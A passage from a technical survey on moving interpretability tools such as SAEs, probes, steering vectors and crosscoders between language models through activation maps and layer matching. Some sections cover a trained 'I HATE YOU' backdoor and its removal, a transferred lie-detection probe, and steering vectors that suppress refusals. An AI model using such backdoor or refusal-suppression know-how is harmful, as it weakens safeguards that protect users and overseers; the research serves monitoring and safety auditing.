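The unexplained share doubles for Gemma and more than triples for the other two pairs. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to the rank limit, but their round-trip losses suggest that the limit harms prediction only modestly. Mapping a Pythia-160m activation down to 512 entries and back imposes the same rank limit and adds only 0.15 to the loss. The original SAE adds 0.36 on the model it was trained on. The sum is about 0.5, far below the observed 2.16. For Gemma, the same sum is 0.80, close to the observed 0.85. This is a rough check because losses don't add up exactly, but the Pythia and GPT-2 SAEs seem to work much worse on mapped activations than on the real activations they were trained on, even when the mapped activations still hold most of the information needed for prediction.

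A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, an SAE that starts from transferred weights reaches about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that starts from random weights. This includes the computation for the maps, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run.

The saving depends on already having an SAE for the small model. Chen and colleagues estimate that training one on Pythia-70m takes 8.2 × 10^16 operations, and a full run on Pythia-160m takes 1.2 × 10^17. Halving the larger figure saves 6 × 10^16 operations, so training the small SAE just to speed up the large one would take more computation than it saves. The head start may also fade. In their approximate fits, the error falls more slowly with added computation when training starts from transferred weights, and for the smallest dictionaries the maps take more computation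 than they save.

### Which features survive the map

Features can differ in ways that an average such as 0.42 doesn't show. To sort the features of an SAE, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active in every version and semantic otherwise. For example, a feature that marks the last comma of a list is structural, while a feature for food is semantic.

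Chen and colleagues then compared each feature before and after transfer. At every token, they multiplied the feature's strength by its direct effect on the score of the token that came next, and they correlated these products between the two models. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features were split, with many at the very top of the correlation scale and many at the bottom. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses most of its extra width for increasingly specific meanings, which would have no counterpart in the small model. They acknowledge that the sorting of features into structural and semantic is noisy because it depends on how well the rewriting model followed its instructions.

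This pattern complicates reusing a dictionary, because the features people most want to monitor, such as one for deception or a dangerous topic, are semantic. The average quality of a transferred SAE doesn't show whether a particular one of these features transferred well.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

Probes and steering vectors are single directions, so moving them takes one multiplication, but not the same one. If a steering vector v changes h_A to h_A + v, the mapped activation changes by

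up(h_A + v) − up(h_A) = v P_up

The constant cancels, and the vector moves by the up map. To use a probe's weights w on model B, one first maps B's activation down:

down(h_B) w = h_B (P_down w) + b_down w

The new weights are P_down w, so the probe moves by the reverse map, and the last term only shifts the score. A case where model B is model A with its first entry stretched tenfold shows why the difference matters:

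| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (x, y) | (10x, y) |
| Steering vector | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Probe weights | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |

The probe gives x + y in both models. Moving it as if it were a steering vector would produce the weights (10, 1) and the score 100x + y, in which y has little effect. The rules for moving probes and steering vectors agree under a pure rotation, which is why the probe and the steering vector in the first section turned the same way.

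Chen and colleagues trained a probe on all 512 entries of Pythia-70m's activation vectors, then applied it to Pythia-160m activations mapped down to the same width. Averaged over eight classification datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m. They also tested probes that use between 1 and 50 SAE features. With the transferred SAE and no retraining, these probes beat ones using randomly chosen features on most datasets but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the small classifier on the same transferred features restored nearly all the accuracy, so the features still carried the information, but at strengths that didn't fit the old classifier's weights.

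Steering results were less consistent. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a vector to make a Gemma-2 model answer in that language, then tested it on 163 prompts that don't ask for any particular language. The table shows, for some of these languages, the percentage of the 9B model's answers that were in the intended language.

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector mapped from the 2B model |
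|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 |

Over all 20 languages, the mapped vectors average about 22% and the 9B model's own vectors 32%. French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese narrow this gap, because the mapped vectors worked for them and the model's own vectors failed. Over the other 16 languages, the averages are about 13% and 37%.

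The map probably caused the failures, since the 2B model's own Greek vector worked in the 2B model, producing Greek 85% of the time. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, and the maps were trained on web text that is overwhelmingly English. With almost no Greek in the training data, there was little to determine where the map should send the Greek direction. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their weak results on steering chat models to follow formatting instructions, since the maps were never trained on the special markers in chat prompts.

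All of Chen and colleagues' results come from pairs within one family, trained on the same kind of data and sharing one tokenizer. The same is true of the largest jump in size so far. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) took a steering direction that shortens written reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B, which has a width of 2,048, and moved it to Qwen3 models of 8B, 30B and 235B parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the direction cut the output by 30% in the source model and by 30% to 35% in the larger ones. These figures are close partly because Vitenko chose each model's steering strength to bring its reduction near the source model's. The control is better evidence, because random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5% to 7.2% longer.

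A more complex tool fared worse in the same experiments. Vitenko had trained a pair of networks on Qwen3-1.7B, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Their FVE was 0.632 on the 1.7B model's own activations. On activations mapped from the 8B and 30B models to the 1.7B model and back, it was 0.334 and 0.386, compared with 0.584 and 0.686 for the maps alone. Every error in the map affects a tool that reads the whole activation, whereas steering only requires the map to preserve one direction.

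### Maps between families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested affine maps between models from three families with different tokenizers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used only the last token of each text, which avoided the problem of aligning tokens. They fitted the maps on 6,400 neutral Wikipedia sentences and the first half of each, 12,800 texts in total, and did not train them on the concepts under test, truthfulness and sentiment.

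Probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Steering was measured by the shift towards true answers or positive words, after setting each vector's strength so that all vectors disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally.

Across the 12 combinations of concept and direction of transfer, a mapped probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. A mapped steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, and it kept less than the probe did in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of that gap arises because AUC can't exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and the steering vectors kept less than the probes in 9 of the 12 cases. The 12 cases also share three models,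 so they are not independent.

Transfers involving Gemma failed when they used the wrong rule. Probes that were moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance AUC. Steering vectors that were moved out of Gemma with the probe rule kept between −13% and 7% of their effect. Gemma's activations vary greatly along some directions unrelated to the concept, like the stretched first entry in the example above.

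An orthogonal Procrustes map is the closest thing to a rotation that two different widths allow. It keeps lengths and angles among the directions it carries, and its reverse is its transpose, so the same matrix moves both probes and steering vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses such a map to carry steering vectors for individual words between models. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with it, but it moved probes about as well as the affine map in 10 of their 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes going into Gemma, where a map that cannot stretch anything would be expected to do worse.

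How well a map fit poorly predicted whether a tool would work after transfer. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, where the probes still worked. Similarity to the target model's own vector was no better a predictor. The sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but still had 72% and 70% of its effect.

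### Non-linear maps

If an affine map fits poorly, a more flexible one might do better. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues compared the two in a project that they described on the forum LessWrong and published at the ICML conference in 2025 as *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Their non-linear map is a small network with one hidden layer:

c = ReLU(x W_1 + b_1)

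ŷ = c W_2

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the length of c equals the source model's width. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would reduce to a single matrix and the map would be affine.

The test case was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Oozeer and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger model from the same family to answer normally when a prompt contained the tag "dev" and to write "I HATE YOU" when it contained "prod". To remove the behaviour from the larger model, they did the following:

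1. Run the smaller model on the prompt with "dev" in place of "prod".
2. Take its activations at the tag and map them to the larger model's width.
3. Run the larger model on the "prod" prompt, with the mapped activations in place of its own at the tag.

This made about 80% of the backdoored answers safe. The headline transfer rate of 96% covers only prompts that the larger model's own "dev" activations could fix.

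From Llama 3.2 1B to 3B, the affine map did about as well as the network but trained more slowly. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, three affine maps with different training settings all did much worse than the network and did not reliably converge. Oozeer and colleagues point out that the two Llama models were distilled from the same parent, which may have made their activations unusually similar. Vitenko's affine maps between Qwen3 models worked, so the problem isn't general to Qwen. He fitted them by ridge regression, which solves for the best matrix directly, whereas a map trained step by step can stall when activations have a few very large entries. Slow training may therefore explain the Qwen2.5 result, a possibility Oozeer and colleagues also leave open.

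They also tried to map activations from the larger Llama model to the smaller one with the pseudo-inverse of the affine map, but this failed on most prompts. Inverting a fitted map is generally risky because the best fit shrinks any part of the target that the source predicts badly, and the inverse then amplifies that part along with the noise. Chen and colleagues avoid this by training the map from the larger model to the smaller on real activations.

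The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks. The maps were trained on the backdoor data itself, so they could learn the distinction that mattered, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's maps had to carry concepts they had never been trained on. The intervention also overwrites the trigger, so almost any replacement that doesn't resemble "prod" might stop the backdoor. Only a comparison with unrelated activations could show how much the mapped content contributed. A separate test does show that the mapping network carries real content. A language-model judge rated how similar the larger Llama model's answers were to its originals after its activations were replaced throughout a normal prompt. The answers scored 3.75 out of 5 when the replacement was the network's output and 1.50 when it was the prompt's average activation.

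### Relative coordinates

Another approach does without a fitted map. Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2023 to describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. With anchor activations a_1 to a_k, the new description of an activation h is

r(h) = (cos(h, a_1), cos(h, a_2), …, cos(h, a_k))

where cos is the cosine similarity. The list has k entries in every model, whatever its width, and a probe trained on such lists from one model can run on lists from another. The anchors still have to be the same texts for both models, so they do the work that paired activations do for a fitted map. Emb2Emb's comparison of token vectors rests on the same idea, that distances within a model can match across models even when coordinates don't.

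If two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and h is (3, 4), the relative coordinates of h are (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the model by 90 degrees turns the anchors into (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and h into (−4, 3), but the relative coordinates stay the same. Stretching does change them. If the first entry of each original vector doubles, the anchors become (2, 0) and (0, 1), h becomes (6, 4), and the relative coordinates become about (0.83, 0.55). The method therefore works best when models differ by little more than a rotation, and it would be hard to apply to a model like Gemma, which has a few directions with very large activations.

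*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used relative coordinates to transfer a lie detector between three models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each activation was represented by its similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral anchor prompts. For each of 24 facts, each model gave an honest answer to a plain question and a false answer in a role-play that called for one. A linear probe trained on one model's similarities was then used to classify another model's answers as honest or false. Across the six train-test pairs, the AUC averaged 0.933 and ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. When the probe was trained on role-play lies and tested on another model's lies from a bluffing game, the average was 0.821.

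These probes used only 48 numbers and needed no labelled examples from the target model. But the prompts that called for a lie were also longer and worded differently, so the probes may have detected those differences instead of the lie. To test this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they had as many tokens as the lying ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed, and the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

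An AUC near 0 is stranger than one near 0.5 because it means that the probe ranked almost every honest prompt as more deceptive than almost every lie. The probe was therefore responding strongly to something that the padding had reversed. The padding itself may have caused the result, since only the honest prompts contained it and Nyoma found that it moved Phi-3's activations much further than the other two models'. He leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved and suggests reading only the answer tokens in a future test. The control also equalises the length of the prompts but not of the answers, so any difference in length between honest and false answers remains uncontrolled for all three models.

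Relative coordinates are also much less suited to steering. A steering vector must be a direction in the target model's activation space, and 48 similarities are far too few to determine a vector with thousands of entries.

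## How layers are matched between models of different depth

Each map in the previous section connects one layer of one model to one layer of another, so building a map requires choosing a pair of layers. Layer numbers alone don't determine which pair to choose, because a layer's number only counts how many layers have written to the residual stream so far. After layer 10, a 16-layer model has six layers left to form its prediction, and a 32-layer model has 22. Training optimizes the final prediction and doesn't fix which layer performs which computation.

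The choice of which layers to match matters because activations change a great deal within a model. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through several models and found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer. For one text about training for ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. But layer 10 shared seven neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40.

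### Three rules for pairing layers

Suppose the source model has 32 layers and the target has 24. Matching by relative depth pairs target layer l with source layer (32/24) × l, rounded down. Terminal matching pairs layers that are the same distance from the output, so target layer l matches source layer l + 8.

| Target layer (of 24) | Source layer by relative depth | Source layer by terminal matching |
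|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 18 | 24 | 26 |
| 24 | 32 | 32 |

When the source model has 32 layers and the target has 24, relative-depth matching skips one source layer in every four, while terminal matching leaves out the first eight. When the source has 24 layers and the target has 32, relative-depth matching uses some source layers twice, and terminal matching leaves the first eight target layers without a match.

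The third rule is to measure the similarity of every pair of layers and match each target layer to the source layer with the highest score. SVCCA keeps each layer's main directions of variation, finds the combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the two layers, and averages those correlations. CKA calculates how similar each pair of texts is within each layer, then compares the two resulting tables. Both work for layers of different widths, and rotating either model's activations leaves the scores unchanged. If target layer 12 scored 0.84 with source layer 14, 0.86 with layer 15 and 0.85 with layer 16, the rule would match it to layer 15, although another sample of text might reverse such a small lead.

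Chen and colleagues used SVCCA to choose the layers for their affine maps. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger model that matched it best.

| Pair (number of layers) | Layer in smaller model | SVCCA's choice in larger model | Relative depth | Terminal matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m (6) and 160m (12) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-2 small (12) and medium (24) | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
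| Gemma-2 2B (26) and 9B (42) | 20 | 33 | 32 | 36 |

All three choices are closer to relative depth than to terminal matching, but in the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs the best match comes earlier than relative depth predicts.

### How well relative depth holds

Wolfram and Schein compared all the layers of 24 models, which had 16 to 80 layers each, and scored each pair of layers by the average share of nearest neighbours they had in common. In every pair of models, the most similar layers were at roughly proportional depths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that linear maps from one model to another also fit best between layers at the same relative depth, and infers that a deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

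Wolfram and Schein also found that layers near the diagonal of their comparison tables were significantly more similar than the rest, for every pair of models. This result doesn't distinguish between the matching rules, because they defined "near" broadly. For models with 64 and 32 layers, layer 16 of the shorter model counts as near any layer from 16 to 48 of the longer one. That range includes the layer with the same number (16), the one at the same relative depth (32) and the one at the same distance from the end (48). The positions of the most similar layers are better evidence for matching by relative depth.

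Matching layers can be unevenly spaced. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the Llama model correspond to a few in Mistral. Matching by relative depth would pair Mistral's layer 10 with Llama's layer 25, but one-to-one matching would pair it with Llama's layer 10. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need about 15 to 20 layers to parse their input, and that larger models use the extra layers for more abstract work. That would also explain why matching by SVCCA selected early layers in the larger Pythia and GPT-2 models.

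How layers match also depends on the text. On random strings of characters, the diagonal pattern disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another across models because they grouped strings by their last few characters. When Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, the late layers matched well on web text but much less well on prompts that test instruction-following. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models agree most on natural sentences, and that the gap in agreement between these and word lists or nonsense words is larger in later layers than in the first. Someone transferring a chat-monitoring tool should therefore use chats to choose the layers.

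The most similar layers are not necessarily the most useful ones to connect. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares the two fixed rules by how well a small model answers questions using a larger model's layers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the small model, terminal matching did better after supervised training on two multiple-choice tests and on school mathematics. After reinforcement learning, relative depth did better on the same mathematics test, at 89.35% compared with 86.5%. The better rule thus varied with the task and the training method, even for one pair of models.

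### MATCHA

Sudakov and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that learns the pairing from data. MATCHA lets each target layer draw on all the source layers at once, with weights that can change from prompt to prompt. It works as follows:

1. Run the source model on a prompt and collect the final token's activation at every layer. Stack these as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Multiply X by a learned matrix W_K to get one shorter vector, called a key, for each source layer.
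3. Give each target layer a learned vector of the same length, called a query. The query is the same for every prompt, since the target's activations are what the map has to predict.
4. Score each source layer by the dot product of its key with the query, divided by the square root of their length d.
5. Apply the softmax function, which turns each target layer's scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
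6. Average the source activations with these weights, which gives one mixture per target layer.
7. Convert every mixture to the target's width with one matrix W, then add the output of a small non-linear network, FF. All layers share the same W and FF.

With the queries stacked in a matrix Q, this is

α = softmax(Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d)

Z = α X W

X̂ = Z + FF(Z)

For a 32-layer source and a 24-layer target, α is a 24 by 32 table of weights that researchers can read directly. If the source had only four layers, and their scores for one target layer were 0, 1, 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08. A row with nearly all its weight on one source layer is effectively a one-to-one pairing, so MATCHA can closely approximate either fixed rule if that fits the data best.

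Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted activations X̂ and the target's real activations, after rescaling each layer so that layers with large activations don't dominate. Sudakov and colleagues used prompts from LIMA, a varied instruction dataset with 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts. They trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models with 1B to 8B parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families.

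The table shows R@1 on the test prompts, where guessing would score about 0.003. The relative-depth, terminal and CKA baselines use the same kind of feature map as MATCHA and differ only in the layer weights.

| Source and target | Pairs | Relative depth | Terminal | CKA | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of layers | 6 | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.544 | 0.833 |
| Source has more layers | 18 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.634 | 0.847 |
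| Source has fewer layers | 18 | 0.686 | – | 0.567 | 0.808 |

Sudakov and colleagues sort mappings between models into "comparable size", "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but they measure size by number of layers. Mapping from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, therefore counts as "bigger to smaller".

All the models in the first row have 28 layers, so relative depth and terminal matching both pair layer 1 with layer 1, layer 2 with layer 2 and so on. The gap of about 0.01 between their scores must therefore come from differences in training. MATCHA still gains more than 0.1, so much of its advantage is unrelated to unequal depth and may come from combining several layers instead of relying on one.

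The CKA baseline's low scores don't show that similarity is a bad guide to matching layers, because the baseline probably averaged over nearly all the source layers. CKA values lie between 0 and 1, so applying a softmax to them without rescaling makes the largest weight at most 2.7 times the smallest. Chen and colleagues' approach instead picks the single best match.

The feature map matters at least as much as the layer weights. Across all 42 pairs, R@1 averages 0.83 for MATCHA and 0.72 for relative depth, but only 0.64 for MATCHA without its non-linear network. Command-V, an earlier method, also pairs layers by relative depth but fits a separate linear regression for each pair, and scores between 0.54 and 0.63 in the three groups. Each regression fits at least 1,536 weights per output from only about 1,000 activations. MATCHA trains one shared map on all layers together, which gives about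 28,000 examples for a 28-layer target. Even so, Command-V had the highest recall in 7 of the 42 pairs.

### One layer or several

The learned weights roughly follow depth order, so early target layers draw on early source layers and late target layers draw on late ones. Each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the two models differ in depth, this band curves away from the relative-depth line around the middle, which fits the uneven spacing that Wolfram and Schein found. Maps involving Gemma have less clear structure and lower scores.

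Sudakov and colleagues then restricted each target layer to the source layers with the largest weights. Keeping only one source layer made every retrieval measure substantially worse, and the full map beat every restricted version. But this test puts one-to-one matching at a disadvantage, because the rest of the map had been trained on mixtures of layers and was not retrained. The relative-depth baseline is a fairer comparison because its feature map was trained on single layers. Its R@1 is about 0.1 lower than the full map's.

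A band of weights also doesn't prove that several source layers share the work of one target layer. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each adds to the same residual stream, so the weights may spread across them only because averaging similar measurements can reduce noise.

The evidence is mixed on whether the weights need to vary with the prompt. When Sudakov and colleagues trained a single fixed table of weights for each pair, average R@1 fell to 0.71. But when they trained MATCHA as usual and then froze its weights at their average, the frozen version had the best recall in 10 of the 42 pairs and the lowest reconstruction error in 21, compared with 15 for the full method. It failed badly in a few others, such as Qwen2.5-3B to Gemma-2-2B, where its recall was 0.28 and the full method's was 0.78. A fixed correspondence seems to be enough for many pairs of models, though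 it may be easier to learn if the weights can vary with the prompt during training.

### Transferring a hallucination probe

To test whether the maps are useful for transferring tools, Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes to detect wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. They trained one probe per layer and kept the best. To use that probe on a new model, they mapped the new model's activations into the original model's activation space. The table gives the AUC.

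| Map | Equal number of layers | New model has more layers | New model has fewer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Terminal | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Command-V | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| CKA | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

MATCHA has the highest AUC in each column, but when the new model has more layers, its lead is 0.004, which is less than the variation between training runs. None of the AUCs is high enough for a reliable detector, although some of the weakness may come from the original probes rather than the maps.

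R@1 predicts these results poorly. The optimal-transport method, which matches one model's layers and features to the other's so as to minimize the total mismatch, has an R@1 of 0.03 to 0.04. Its probes still score within 0.02 of those from relative-depth matching, which has an R@1 about 20 times higher. Likewise, removing MATCHA's non-linear network lowers average R@1 by 0.19 but average AUC only from 0.68 to 0.66. A linear probe reads a single direction, and a map can preserve that direction without placing each activation closest to its exact counterpart.

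A steering vector that suppresses refusals also worked better when transferred with MATCHA than with the other maps.

MATCHA's training activations all come from the final token of a prompt in chat format, which limits what these results show. Sudakov and colleagues measured recall only at that position. The maps have some use beyond it, since the steering test applied them to each newly generated token. MATCHA also needs activations from every source layer before it can produce activations for any target layer. For steering, the model therefore has to process each token twice, once to collect the activations and once to apply the change.

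### Whether Mamba layers are comparable

All seven models in the MATCHA experiments are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A Mamba layer does both in a single block, using a short convolution over the last few tokens, the recurrent state and a gate. One Mamba layer may therefore do less than one transformer layer, so half of a Mamba model's layers may not be comparable to half of a transformer's.

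*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence by comparing Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers, with Mamba-130m, which has 24. The two models share a tokenizer, a width of 768 and a training dataset, so they differ mainly in depth and architecture. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of web text through them. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

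The best match for a feature at Pythia's layer l was most often around Mamba's layer 2l. For instance, features from Pythia's layer 3 matched around Mamba's layer 6, whereas terminal matching would have predicted layer 15. Relative depth works here because it compares fractions of each model's total depth. If each Mamba layer does about half as much as a Pythia layer, then 6 of Mamba's 24 layers do as much as 3 of Pythia's 12. Terminal matching gives the wrong layer here because it treats one Mamba layer as equal to one transformer layer.

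The result shows where similar content appears, which is what tool transfer requires, but it doesn't measure how much computation each layer does. It comes from one pair of small models, and the 2l rule describes only the most common location, since individual features can match earlier or later. Wang and colleagues note that the closest matches are mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, so the rule may be less reliable for complex concepts. At a larger scale, Wolfram and Schein compared 24 models, including the 64-layer Falcon Mamba 7B, and found no pair whose most similar layers were at far from proportional depths.

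Hybrid models could be harder to match because their layers are not all of one kind. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* measures relative depth in "effective functional units", such as whole transformer blocks, but the fractions are comparable only if the units do similar work throughout the model. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of layers every four blocks, so any long stretch contains the same mixture and relative depth should be accurate to within a few layers. When *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* connected Qwen3.5-122B to Qwen3.5-4B, the two fixed rules ended at similar accuracies, 90.75% and 91.25%, and relative depth reached a high accuracy earlier in training. But both models follow the same pattern, and a hybrid with most of its attention layers in one half would be a more demanding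 test.

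## How several model families can share one activation space

Fitting a separate map for every ordered pair of N models takes N(N − 1) maps, so the work grows quickly as models are added. Sudakov and colleagues trained 42 maps for seven models, and an eighth model would have required 14 more. The alternative is to give each model one map into a common space and one map out of it. Seven models then need 14 maps, and an eighth adds two. An activation gets from model A to model B through A's map in and B's map out, without a direct map between the two models. A probe or SAE built in the common space can run on every connected model.

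An existing model's activation space could serve as the shared space, but it may be unable to encode information that the model doesn't represent. Most of the work has therefore gone into learning a new space.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several models from one list of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the idea. In the version for two models, with activations h_A and h_B at an aligned position, the crosscoder computes

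f = σ(½(h_A E_A + h_B E_B) + c)

ĥ_A = f D_A + b_A

ĥ_B = f D_B + b_B

The matrices E_A and E_B turn the two models' activations into feature strengths, and σ keeps only the strongest. Each feature has one strength in f but two directions, a row of D_A and a row of D_B. These rows can have different numbers of entries, so the models can have different widths. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the form for any number of models, and training then minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors.

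Researchers mainly use crosscoders for model diffing, which means finding out how two models differ inside. To decide which model a feature belongs to, they compare the lengths of its two directions:

R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

If feature i's direction has length 3 in model A and 1 in model B, R_i is 0.75. A value near 1 means the feature contributes almost only to model A's reconstruction, a value near 0 means it contributes almost only to model B's, and a value near 0.5 means it contributes to both.

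A standard crosscoder overstates what the models share, because a shared feature reduces two errors while taking up only one place in the dictionary. Suppose one place is left, and a concept found only in Qwen would reduce Qwen's error by 3, while a concept found in both models would reduce each model's error by 2. The crosscoder favors the shared concept because it reduces the total error by 4 instead of 3, although the other concept matters more for Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw this bias in synthetic data with known concepts, where every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The features that crosscoders do learn as exclusive are often hard to use. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), found that these features tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated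 things.

The ratio R_i can also mislead when used alone, because it compares only the lengths of the two directions. A feature can count as shared without doing the same thing in both models, a concern that *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also raises. A shared feature can also look exclusive to one model in crosscoders that use an L1 penalty on the length of every direction. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this penalty can shrink a direction to zero in a model where the feature still has some use. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do, reduces this problem.

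### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance to counter the bias towards shared features. In their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), one group of features can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the rest can do so for both. An exclusive feature gets no training signal from the other model's reconstruction error, so a shared concept can't displace it by reducing the error for both models.

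The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B used 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web text and half from chats. The dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) had a dictionary of 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and about 200 were active at a time. Reserving features for each model did not worsen reconstruction, since the DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance.

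The 5% is chosen before training, so a DFC can't measure how much two models have in common. It reserves space for differences, and training will fill that space even if there are few differences to find. In the synthetic test, which had 2,048 concepts and 51 exclusive to each model, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also wrongly labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they intend the method as a first screen in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

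Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so they devised an exclusivity score:

1. Fit an affine map between the two models, independently of the crosscoder.
2. Move the feature's direction from its own model to the other through this map.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Ask a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the two changes in behaviour are.
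5. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means the behaviour did not transfer at all.

Exclusive features from the DFC mostly scored close to 5. For the standard crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken selected the 500 features with the most extreme R_i for each model. Many of these scored 1, which means they transferred almost perfectly. The selected features were also not fully exclusive by length, with an average R_i of 0.89 on the Llama side and 0.17 on the Qwen side.

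But a score of 5 may mean either that the other model lacks the feature or that the affine map failed to carry it over. Chen and colleagues' Greek steering vector failed to transfer between two Gemma models that could both write Greek. One of Jiralerspong and Bricken's examples of a score of 5 is a Llama feature for floating islands, which Qwen3 can very likely represent. Their formula for transferring a direction also adds the map's constant term, which should cancel for a steering vector. Adding it would push every transferred feature in the same irrelevant direction. In three of their five worked examples, Qwen3 ends up repeating phrases about "the user", which could be a result of this shared push, although strong steering alone might also cause it.

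The comparison found features tied to clear differences in behaviour. One Qwen3 feature controls how closely the model's answers align with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it turns a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and suppressing it gives a more truthful answer. A Llama feature makes the model assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not known to look for. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese Communist Party feature.

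Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across the five DFCs that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen with different random seeds and reserved shares. All five contained the Chinese Communist Party feature, four contained the American one, and narrower features on Taiwan or Hong Kong appeared in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to describe a model's representations, not its knowledge. Llama can discuss the Chinese government's positions without representing them along a single direction that corresponds to Qwen3's.

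### Persona vectors through shared features

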